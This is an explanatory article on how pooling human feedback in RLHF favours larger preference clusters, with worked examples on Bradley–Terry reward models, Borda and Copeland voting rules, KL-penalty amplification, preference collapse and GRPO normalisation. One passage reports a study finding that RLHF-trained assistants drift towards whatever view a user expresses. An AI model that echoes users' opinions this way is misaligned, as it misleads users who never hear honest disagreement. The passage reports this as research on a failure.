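# Minority Preferences in AI Training on Pooled Human Feedback: Fairness Harm, Alignment Failure or Both?

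## How does pooled feedback train a model, and who is the minority?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model using people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At this stage, called pre-training, it reproduces whatever the writing contained, including abuse and bias. RLHF is part of a later stage, post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. People compare responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

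Those people often disagree. Developers commonly pool the feedback, putting all the judgements into one training set without regard to who gave them. Researchers in machine learning, philosophy and social choice theory (the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions) have asked whose judgements the model follows, and whether people whose judgements it does not follow have a legitimate complaint.

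### From one comparison to a changed model

The standard procedure has three steps, which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full. First, the developer trains the model on good example answers to produce a starting model that can hold a conversation.

Suppose a tenant writes that a landlord will not return a deposit and asks what to do. The starting model produces two responses. Response A is a page long and gives the steps in order and a draft letter, while Response B is only three sentences. Ten annotators, the people a developer pays to judge responses, read both. Seven pick A and three pick B.

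In the second step the developer fits a reward model, a separate model that gives every response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]}}$$

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of response A. The number κ, called choice sharpness, measures how reliably a person picks the response they value more. At κ = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at a very high κ people almost never pick the response they value less. Chakraborty and colleagues leave κ out, which is the same as setting it to 1. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For the tenant's question taken alone, with κ =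 1, a seven-to-three split gives A a lead of about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 7/3). That one number represents all ten people, so it already involves some averaging. Single-reward training means fitting one reward model to everybody's feedback and then training the assistant to score well on it.

The third step changes the assistant itself. Mathematically the assistant is a policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

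$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model π_ref. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) writes the weight as 1/β instead, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

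If A and B were the only possible responses and the starting model gave each half the time, training with β = 1 would raise A's share to 70 per cent. A smaller β would raise it further.

In practice, training differs from this sketch in several ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model and discard the split. The tenant's question would then enter the data only as a win for A, with no record of the three annotators who chose B. Developers also cannot collect judgements on every possible prompt and response, so the reward model has to generalize to ones nobody rated, and developers have to hope that the sampled annotators' choices hold for a much larger population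 of users.

### Who gives the feedback

Paid annotators are the classic source of feedback, but they are rarely a representative sample of the people who will use the model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual pool as crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, largely from Western, educated and rich societies. A better sample would fix part of the problem, and they consider that part relatively tractable.

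Annotators work under instructions, so their answers may not reflect their own preferences. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three jobs an annotator might have: extending the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and exercising some authority over the model as a representative of the wider population. A worker who answers the question "Which best fits company policy?" is doing the first job, and the answer is little evidence of what that worker would want as a user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to users at all. Even with careful selection and detailed instructions, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement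 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the annotators' perspectives on language still shape the output and will not suit every user.

Users also provide feedback, through thumbs-up buttons and saved conversations. They are closer to the population served, but only some press the buttons or let a company keep their chats, and there is no particular reason to think these users share the preferences of the rest.

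AI models now do some of the grading. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares responses using a list of written principles. People can still disagree about what the list should include, and Halpern and colleagues observe that somebody must still use discretion when two principles conflict. Few people have written these lists. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public contribute to one, and it included only US citizens. They also quote a principle that favors the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience", so the grading model must infer what a very large and varied part of humanity would object to.

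### What the laboratories disclose

All four large developers considered here acknowledge using human input, though in differing detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers hired through data-work platforms, and states that post-training aims for the values in Claude's written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds preference data used during reinforcement learning, feedback that users send by button, chats that users allow the company to keep, and data from employees' use of internal models.

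Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that post-training for the Gemini 3 Pro family used human-preference data, along with user chats and data from Google's workforce. Google seems to use AI graders too, since its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* mention "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same report, Google declined to name its main sources of new human-made data, citing safety and security.

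OpenAI and Meta are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers ChatGPT and Codex interactions (subject to opt-outs) and data made by vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention preference comparisons. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark refers to user interactions and material curated by "external vendor networks and Meta personnel". Meta says elsewhere that labels on its training data may include human ratings.

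In these training summaries, none of the four companies states how many people compare responses, which countries they live in, or how it combines conflicting judgements. An outsider therefore cannot tell which users the annotators resemble.

The companies publish such summaries because the EU's AI Act requires them to, a requirement enforced since 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, has located 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one and lack it. For usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F, it gives Gemini 3 Pro a C and Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark a D+. Before enforcement began, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave the average developer 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. That edition also added indicators and companies, so the fall does not reflect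 growing secrecy alone.

### Three senses of "minority"

Writers on this subject use "minority" for groups that may not be the same. In a hypothetical example, users of an assistant for workplace questions fall into three preference clusters, or groups with similar preferences. The developer recruits annotators through a low-paying platform, and the mix of annotators differs from the mix of users.

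| Cluster | Share of users | Share of annotators | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office professionals | 50% | 20% | Long, with references |
| Members of an ethnic group that faces discrimination at work | 40% | 70% | Short |
| Programmers | 10% | 10% | Short |

Short replies win four comparisons out of five, and after training the model gives short replies nearly always.

The programmers are a statistical minority, meaning a cluster with a small population share (w), here a tenth of users, but they get exactly what they want. The office professionals are the worst-served group, meaning the cluster that gets the least from the trained model, though they are half of all users. The members of the ethnic group are a disadvantaged group, meaning one with less social power or legal protection against discrimination, but they are neither few nor badly served by this model. Whether a group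 is a statistical minority also depends on where its share is measured, since the professionals have a w of 0.5 among users and 0.2 in the feedback.

Technical papers mostly study the case where a small cluster is also the worst served. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, used film reviews to set up a majority that cared about positive sentiment and a minority that cared about brevity. Their single-reward model learned to write very positive text and ignored brevity. This clearly shows a small cluster losing out, but people who like short film reviews are not a disadvantaged group in any ordinary sense. As for disadvantaged groups, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite studies that found age and caste discrimination in language models. That discrimination could come from the pre-training text, so it does not by itself show that anybody was outvoted in the feedback.

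### Taste, values and mistakes

The three annotators who preferred the short reply to the tenant may simply like short replies, which is a difference in taste. Suppose instead that the tenant asks whether to withhold the last month's rent to make up for the deposit, and one response recommends it while the other says it is wrong to break a contract. Annotators who disagree about this pair may well differ in values. An annotator may also pick the long reply without noticing that the draft letter gives the wrong legal deadline, which is a labelling error.

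Two follow-up questions would help a lot to sort these cases. If each person saw the pair again with the deadline pointed out, the one who made an error would withdraw the choice and the others would repeat theirs. If they were asked whether other users should get the same reply, someone who just prefers brevity would probably not mind either way, while someone with a moral objection probably would.

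Developers rarely have answers to such questions, because a pairwise comparison records only the choice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale stress that it contains no reason or strength of feeling, and that annotators cannot use it to separate what they like from what they think is good for the public. Their analysis of open-ended answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave shows how much this leaves out. Truthfulness, requested by 49 per cent, was the only value that more than a quarter asked for, and those who requested it meant different things: some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Safety restrictions had both supporters and opponents. The answers were brief and unprepared, so they are weak evidence of settled convictions, but the disagreements in them do not look like mistakes.

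The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish random errors from real disagreements. Ten people might split seven to three for A over B because they all slightly prefer A but choose unreliably, or because seven firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. In both cases, the fitted score for A is 0.85 higher than the score for B. Following the majority serves everyone in the first case, but in the second it gives three people a response they did not want. Standard practice handles both cases the same way, treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

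Whether that treatment is a fault depends partly on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that if they extend the designers' judgement, dissent can count as noise and a majority label is often enough. The same may be true if they provide evidence about a fact, since a majority of many people will usually be right if each is right more often than wrong and they err independently. If they provide evidence about a community's standards, a majority label is not enough, because the aim is to estimate the split. And if they act as representatives, the choice of rule becomes a matter of fairness and legitimacy. Majority rule is the usual default, and Coyne notes that the case for it is strongest where people vote on many issues and the losers of one vote can win another. A cluster that wants the same unpopular thing every time cannot expect to win later votes.

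Suppose a model reliably gives the larger cluster what it wants, and the smaller cluster's choices were not mistakes. Has something gone wrong, and if so, what? The result could be unfair to the smaller cluster. It could be an alignment failure, meaning that the model does not conform to whatever it was supposed to conform to, or it could endanger someone. It could also be an ordinary drawback of building one model for people who want different things.

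## Why does one reward model favour the larger group?

When a developer fits one reward model to pooled feedback, every comparison counts equally, so a group that supplies more comparisons has more influence on the scores. If there are only two responses, the one that most annotators pick gets the higher score. With three or more, the scores also depend on how each group ranks the remaining responses, and another response can outscore the larger group's favourite.

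### Pooling averages the clusters

Suppose one cluster supplies 80 per cent of the comparisons and another supplies 20 per cent. Shown responses A and B, members of the larger cluster pick A nine times in ten, and members of the smaller cluster pick it one time in ten. A comparison taken at random from the pool then favours A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For any number of clusters, the pooled probability is

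$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\,P_u(A \succ B \mid x)$$

where w_u is cluster u's share of the feedback and P_u is the chance that one of its members picks A. Chakraborty and colleagues build their theory on this sum.

Fitting the reward model does not separate the clusters again. Let q be the probability of A that the model predicts. For this pair, the developer minimises the average loss

$$-\big[\,P\log q + (1-P)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

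and setting the derivative to zero gives q = P. The clusters' own probabilities enter only through the sum.

With choice sharpness κ set to 1, a probability of 0.74 gives A a lead of about 1.05. A reward model trained only on the larger cluster would give A a lead of 2.20, and one trained only on the smaller cluster would give B the same lead. Pooling therefore understates the larger cluster's preference for A and reverses the smaller cluster's preference for B.

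With two clusters, the pooled probability differs from each cluster's own probability by (1 − w) times the difference between the clusters, where w is that cluster's share of the feedback. The clusters here differ by 0.8, so the error is 0.16 for the larger cluster and 0.64 for the smaller one. Because w is based on feedback, a person who labels a thousand pairs counts a thousand times, and a cluster that labels nothing has a w of zero.

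Averaging does less damage when the groups care about different things. In the film-review experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the 80 per cent who wanted positive sentiment were indifferent to length, and the 20 per cent who wanted brevity were indifferent to sentiment. If two reviews are equally positive, the pooled probability of choosing the shorter one is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A well-fitted reward model should still score it higher, yet the trained model did not favour shorter reviews. One possible reason is that a longer review has more room for praise, so the two aims would conflict more often than they first appear to. Another is that policy training can widen a small gap in the reward model.

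### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how far single-reward training leaves a cluster from the model it would ideally have. They put cluster u's own reward function into the usual training objective. The alignment gap is the difference between the best value any policy could reach on that objective and the value that the single-reward policy reaches. The theorem gives

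$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{D^2}$$

The term (1 − w_u) is larger for smaller clusters, and ε measures how distinctive the cluster is. The proof measures how far apart clusters are by total variation distance, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between two clusters' chances of picking A. It labels the two clusters that are furthest apart u and j. Then ε is how much further u is from j than the next most distant cluster is. If there are only two clusters, ε is the distance between them.

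Of the other symbols, D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that represent a response, λ_ψ reflects how well those features tell responses apart, and L_π depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a reward model that can match the pooled probabilities. It also assumes that no response has zero probability and that one cluster is more distant than all the others.

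The formula should not be used for calculation, because the last step of its proof substitutes a bound on a distance where the square of that distance is required. The argument supports ε²(1 − w_u)², which is smaller than the printed ε(1 − w_u). Both bounds are higher for clusters that are more distinct or smaller, but size has a limited effect. Shrinking a cluster from half of the feedback to one eleventh raises (1 − w_u) only from 0.5 to 0.91, while ε can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof defines the "minority" as the most distant cluster, whatever its size.

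The theorem is also limited in what it shows about RLHF because its gap compares each cluster's result with that of a policy made for that cluster alone. If two clusters have different ideal policies, no shared policy can bring both gaps to zero, including one trained with the maximin method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose as a remedy. Part of the "impossibility" therefore comes from sharing one model at all. Pooling feedback affects how the shortfall is divided, giving a cluster a larger share the less feedback it supplies.

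### A test with simulated annotators

In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues tested the reward-model step with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. One group was instructed to prefer responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other to prefer responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model matched each group's choices on test data.

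| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than guessing, which would score 0.5. Training an assistant on its scores would push the assistant away from the minority's choices more often than towards them. Accuracy for the majority rises only slightly, from 0.668 to 0.716.

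About three quarters of the minority's loss in accuracy comes in the first step, from 1:1 to 2:1. Under the averaging formula, when the two groups disagree on a pair, the pooled probability crosses 0.5 as soon as one group is larger, and the reward model scores that group's preferred response higher. A more lopsided ratio then widens the gap between the scores, but accuracy depends only on which response scored higher. Even a minority of one third can therefore lose most of its influence on this measure.

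The last column is a plain average of the two groups' accuracies, so it falls as the minority's accuracy falls. A developer would more likely test on data with the same mix as the training data. With the groups weighted by that mix, accuracy at 10:1 is 0.689, almost the same as the 0.686 at 1:1, so the developer couldn't tell from that figure that the model had stopped predicting the minority's preferences.

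The test is limited because the researchers chose instructions that conflict, and because a language model following an instruction is probably more consistent than a person. The experiment shows that the averaging works as the theory predicts when clusters disagree, but it does not show how far real annotators fall into clusters like these.

### The reward model as a voting rule

With three or more responses, the groups' shares alone no longer determine the result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none.

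The theorem needs three conditions: unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and an unrestricted reward model, meaning one that can give any response any score regardless of the others. The proof is short, and Halpern and colleagues give perhaps the simplest version. At the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot reduce the loss. For a response y, that condition works out as

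$$\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\,r(y)-r(z)\,]}} \;=\; \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

where z runs over all the responses and a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side adds up how often y really wins, which is its Borda count up to a constant. The left-hand side adds up how often the model predicts that y will win. That prediction depends on r(y) through the same increasing function for every response, because all of them face the same list of rivals. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse also holds.

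Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues added that, in RLHF, a developer who thinks of fitting the reward model as statistical estimation is also applying a voting rule. In their small synthetic experiment, the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) restates the consequence that an assistant trained without a KL penalty always gives the response with the highest Borda count.

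Borda count does not always favour the majority. Suppose 100 annotators see a long, a medium and a short reply to the tenant's question about the deposit. Fifty-five of them like detail and rank the replies long, medium, short. The other 45 dislike the long reply and rank them medium, short, long. The long reply gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, the medium reply gets 55 + 45 × 2 = 145, and the short reply gets 45. The medium reply wins, although a majority ranks the long one first.

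The long reply would also win a majority vote against either of the others. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list the failure to select it among the known weaknesses that RLHF takes over from Borda. Solving the equations above for this example, with κ = 1, gives the medium reply a score about 0.53 higher than the long reply, which in turn scores about 0.99 higher than the short one. Those scores do not reproduce the data very well:

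| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 55% | 37% |
| Long over short | 55% | 73% |
| Medium over short | 100% | 82% |

A single scale of scores cannot match all three percentages, so the fitted scores get each reply's total right but the individual comparisons wrong, including one where they predict the wrong winner.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar five-person case, in which three people like blue best and two like red best. Red wins by seven points to six because nobody puts it last. The paper calls this outcome counterintuitive, but it is not obviously bad. In the tenant example, everybody gets their first or second choice, whereas the long reply would give 45 people their last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrower but stronger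 support. They also report the standard criticism that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### When the larger cluster wins

A small cluster does well under Borda when its favourite is also acceptable to the larger cluster. If the 45 annotators had ranked the replies c, b, a, the reverse of the majority's order, the points would have been 110, 100 and 90, and the long reply would have won. Whenever two clusters rank the responses in opposite orders, the reward model reproduces the larger cluster's ranking, whether that cluster makes up 51 per cent of the annotators or 95 per cent.

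A cluster that agrees on its first choice is certain to get it only if its share exceeds (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of responses. This threshold is half for two responses, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. The hardest case is when everyone else's first choice is the cluster's second. Most disagreements will be less extreme, and a cluster with 60 per cent will often win comfortably.

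When there are only two possible responses, there is no compromise to choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less often. Borda count favours the response that the majority prefers, regardless of how much more the information matters to the students who need it.

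The choice of responses to compare can also decide which group wins. In the tenant example, all 100 annotators rank the short reply below the medium one. If the developer left the short reply out, the long reply would beat the medium reply by 55 to 45. Including it helps the medium reply by giving it a point from every annotator. Social choice theorists call near-duplicate candidates clones, and Borda is well known to be sensitive to them. Halpern and colleagues consider the problem especially natural for language models, because developers sample the candidate responses from a model that tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Extra versions of the long reply could help the majority in the same way, so which group benefits depends partly on what the starting model writes most often.

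Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 55 who like detail pretended to rank the medium reply last, the points would become 110 for the long reply, 90 for the medium and 100 for the short, and they would get their first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. The incentive probably matters little for workers who are paid per task and will never use the product, but users who give feedback on an assistant they rely on have more reason to misreport.

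Actual reward models also fail one of the theorem's conditions. They are neural networks that must score responses nobody has rated, so their shared parameters tie the score of one response to the scores of others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in a set of features. They constructed a case in which every voter prefers one candidate to another but the fitted reward ranks the two the other way round, which Borda never does. Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons together, and a good fit to the ones that dominate the loss can reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof establishes that such cases exist, but not how common they are. For a trained network, the Borda result is therefore a good guide to the method's tendency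 but does not guarantee any particular ranking.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Everything so far assumes that the developer keeps the split of votes on each pair, but developers of many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote.

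This happens because the vote replaces every pooled probability above one half with 1 and every one below it with 0. In the tenant example, the percentages of 55, 55 and 100 all become 100. The long reply now wins two contests, the medium reply one and the short reply none, which matches the majority's ranking. The medium reply loses the advantage it had as a compromise. The training data are also identical to what 100 annotators would have produced if they all shared the majority's ranking, so the preferences of the 45 who disagreed are lost, just as those of a minority of five would be.

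In practice a small panel judges each pair of responses, and a minority sometimes wins the vote by chance. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators prefer one response, the rest prefer the other, and everyone votes for the response they prefer. With one randomly chosen annotator per pair, the minority's choice becomes the label 20 per cent of the time. With a panel of three, the minority needs at least two seats, which happens about 10 per cent of the time, and with a panel of five it wins about 6 per cent of the time. Developers add annotators to reduce errors, which works when the dissenters are mistaken, but if they have a real preference, a larger panel removes more of it from the data. Recording the individual votes would avoid this at no extra labelling cost.

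Some researchers deliberately aim for majority rule. An and Du review loss functions that directly approximate Copeland's and other voting rules, so that a developer can choose the rule openly. Copeland's rule would fix one problem with Borda's, which can pass over a Condorcet winner. It would not help a small cluster that faces a united majority, because the majority's preferred option would win every pairwise contest.

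Majority labels also exaggerate how much annotators agree. If the long reply wins every recorded comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so its lead grows indefinitely unless large scores are limited, as they are in the analysis by Siththaranjan and colleagues. In policy training, a preference shared by 55 per cent of annotators then looks the same as a unanimous one.

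## How does policy training widen the gap?

Even if a developer keeps every annotator's vote and fits a reward model whose predictions match the pooled probabilities exactly, policy training can give the larger cluster far more than its share. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with two responses, one preferred by 51 per cent of people and the other by 49 per cent. The reward model scores the more popular response only 0.04 higher. But if the developer maximises the average score with no KL penalty, the best policy gives that response every time, because any probability on the other one lowers the average.

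### What the penalty preserves

With a KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,z)/\beta}}$$

The numerator multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by a factor that grows with the score, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the best policy because, for each prompt, the training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, and that divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two are identical.

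With two responses and κ = 1, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where P is the pooled probability of choosing A. In the tenant example, seven annotators out of ten chose the long reply, A, so the odds in the feedback are 7 to 3. The table gives A's share after training for three starting models.

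| Starting model's share of A | Trained share, β = 1 | Trained share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 99.998% |
| 10% | 20.6% | 99.8% |

When the starting model favours neither reply, a policy trained with β = 1 reproduces the annotators' split. With β = 0.1, the 7-to-3 odds are raised to the tenth power, becoming about 4,784 to 1, and the short reply's share falls to 0.02 per cent. If the starting model already gives the long reply 90 per cent of the time, β = 1 leaves the short reply 4.5 per cent, although 30 per cent of annotators chose it. In the last row the starting model favours the short reply, and with β = 1 the majority's preferred reply gets only about a fifth of the probability. A strong penalty therefore preserves the starting model's leaning, while a weak one gives nearly all the probability to the higher-scoring response.

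Developers usually choose weak penalties. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a model trained on an 80 to 20 split gives the majority's response 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even the 51 to 49 split becomes 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

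These figures need some caution because a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The policy depends only on the ratio of the rewards to β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The formula also describes the policy that perfect training would eventually reach. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early, which leaves the policy closer to the starting model, would reduce the distortion without removing it.

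Amplification does not always benefit the larger cluster. In the earlier three-reply example, the reward model scored the medium reply 0.53 higher than the long one, although 55 per cent of annotators ranked the long reply first. With β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give each reply would end up giving the medium one 99.5 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that a weak penalty can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

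### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where a policy gives almost no probability to responses that a substantial minority prefers. Slocum and colleagues describe a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers attract 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of people. If the scores reproduce those shares and the starting model gives each answer equal probability, a model trained with β = 0.1 gives the most popular answer about 99.996 per cent of the time. The answers preferred by the other 45 per cent share the remaining 0.004 per cent.

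Xiao and colleagues prove a narrower result than the name suggests. They show that the standard objective does not in general reproduce the reward model's preference probabilities, even when the reward model is perfect. An exact match requires β = 1 and a starting model that gives every response the same probability, which no useful language model does. Replacing KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family does not fix this. They ask for a match only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste, so they do not fault a model for always answering a factual question correctly.

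Their formal example of collapse under a KL penalty concerns a starting model that gives one of two responses zero probability. Training multiplies the starting probabilities, so it cannot bring that response back. Something similar happens when the starting split is 99 to 1. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the rare response, training with β = 1 raises its share only from 1 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The majority loses out in this case, so collapse inherited from the starting model can affect a cluster of any size.

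A weak penalty makes a minority position in the feedback nearly disappear from the output. Xiao and colleagues note in an appendix that with β = 0.1, a response preferred by more than 70 per cent ends up with over 99 per cent of the probability. The formula gives a lower threshold of 61.3 per cent if the two responses start out equally likely.

Both papers attribute the collapse to the KL penalty, which is a little misleading, since removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues give a more useful diagnosis, that the penalty keeps the policy's responses both varied and close to the starting model's. A developer who lowers the penalty's weight, β, so that the assistant learns more from feedback therefore also makes its responses less varied. Several remedies control the two effects separately.

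Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, which are small and old by current standards. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared the probabilities that the starting model gave them. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word), so it shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

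That explanation weakens the evidence for collapse. Because there are many more possible long replies than short ones, a starting model could give long replies half the time even if any particular long reply were far less probable than any particular short one. A lopsided ratio between the probabilities of two exact texts therefore does not show that one kind of answer is missing. The experiments also did not separate users by preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse disproportionately affects underrepresented groups, but their paper reports no such result.

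Some amplification may be desirable where the dissenting votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report 37 per cent disagreement between raters in their training data, and much of it is thought to be random error.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can reveal what the user wants. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that assistants trained with RLHF tend to move towards whatever view a user expresses. A user who states an unusual opinion may therefore hear it repeated, even if the assistant almost never volunteers it. The paper regards this as a failure too, because the user never meets any disagreement. This tendency suggests that collapse would matter most for people who ask a question without saying what kind of answer they want.

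### Does GRPO suppress minority signals?

The closed-form policy shows where training should end up, but the algorithm that does the training could add a bias of its own. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, argue that a very common one does. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, gives each a reward R, and calculates an "advantage" for each:

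$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The "group" in the name is the set of responses, not people. Wang and colleagues claim that this normalisation treats rewards from different users as interchangeable, and so favours dominant preferences and suppresses minority ones.

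For that to happen, rewards from different clusters would have to enter the same mean or standard deviation, but in the paper's notation they do not. The model writes each set of responses to a prompt q for a user preference p, and the published algorithm scores the whole set by p. The mean for a minority user's prompt therefore comes entirely from responses scored by that user's preference. Clusters mix only afterwards, when the algorithm combines the updates from many prompts, and a cluster with fewer prompts then contributes less. The same is true of any method that averages over its data, including P-GRPO, the alternative that Wang and colleagues propose.

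Other parts of the paper describe a different procedure. In an overview diagram, standard GRPO subtracts a single batch mean from the rewards of both a majority that averages 0.8 and a minority that averages 0.3. One of the baselines also normalises within each cluster "rather than globally". If an implementation pooled rewards this way, with equal numbers from each cluster, the mean would be 0.55 and most of the minority's responses would get a negative advantage. But the shared mean would mostly add noise, because in basic policy-gradient training, subtracting a fixed number from every reward for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. A shared standard deviation would do more lasting damage to a cluster whose rewards vary little, because its updates would stay small.

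A worked example in the paper's appendix also fails to support the claim. In it, three clusters of equal size have pass rates (the chance that a response satisfies the user) of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average size of the advantage is 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Average advantage with GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
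|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The formula does not include cluster size, and a majority that the model satisfies nine times in ten gets the same signal as a minority that it satisfies one time in ten. The last column, which is not in the appendix, shows that dividing by the standard deviation helps the clusters at the extremes. They get 60 per cent of the middle cluster's signal with the division and 36 per cent without it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also finds that, in general, this division puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest prompts.

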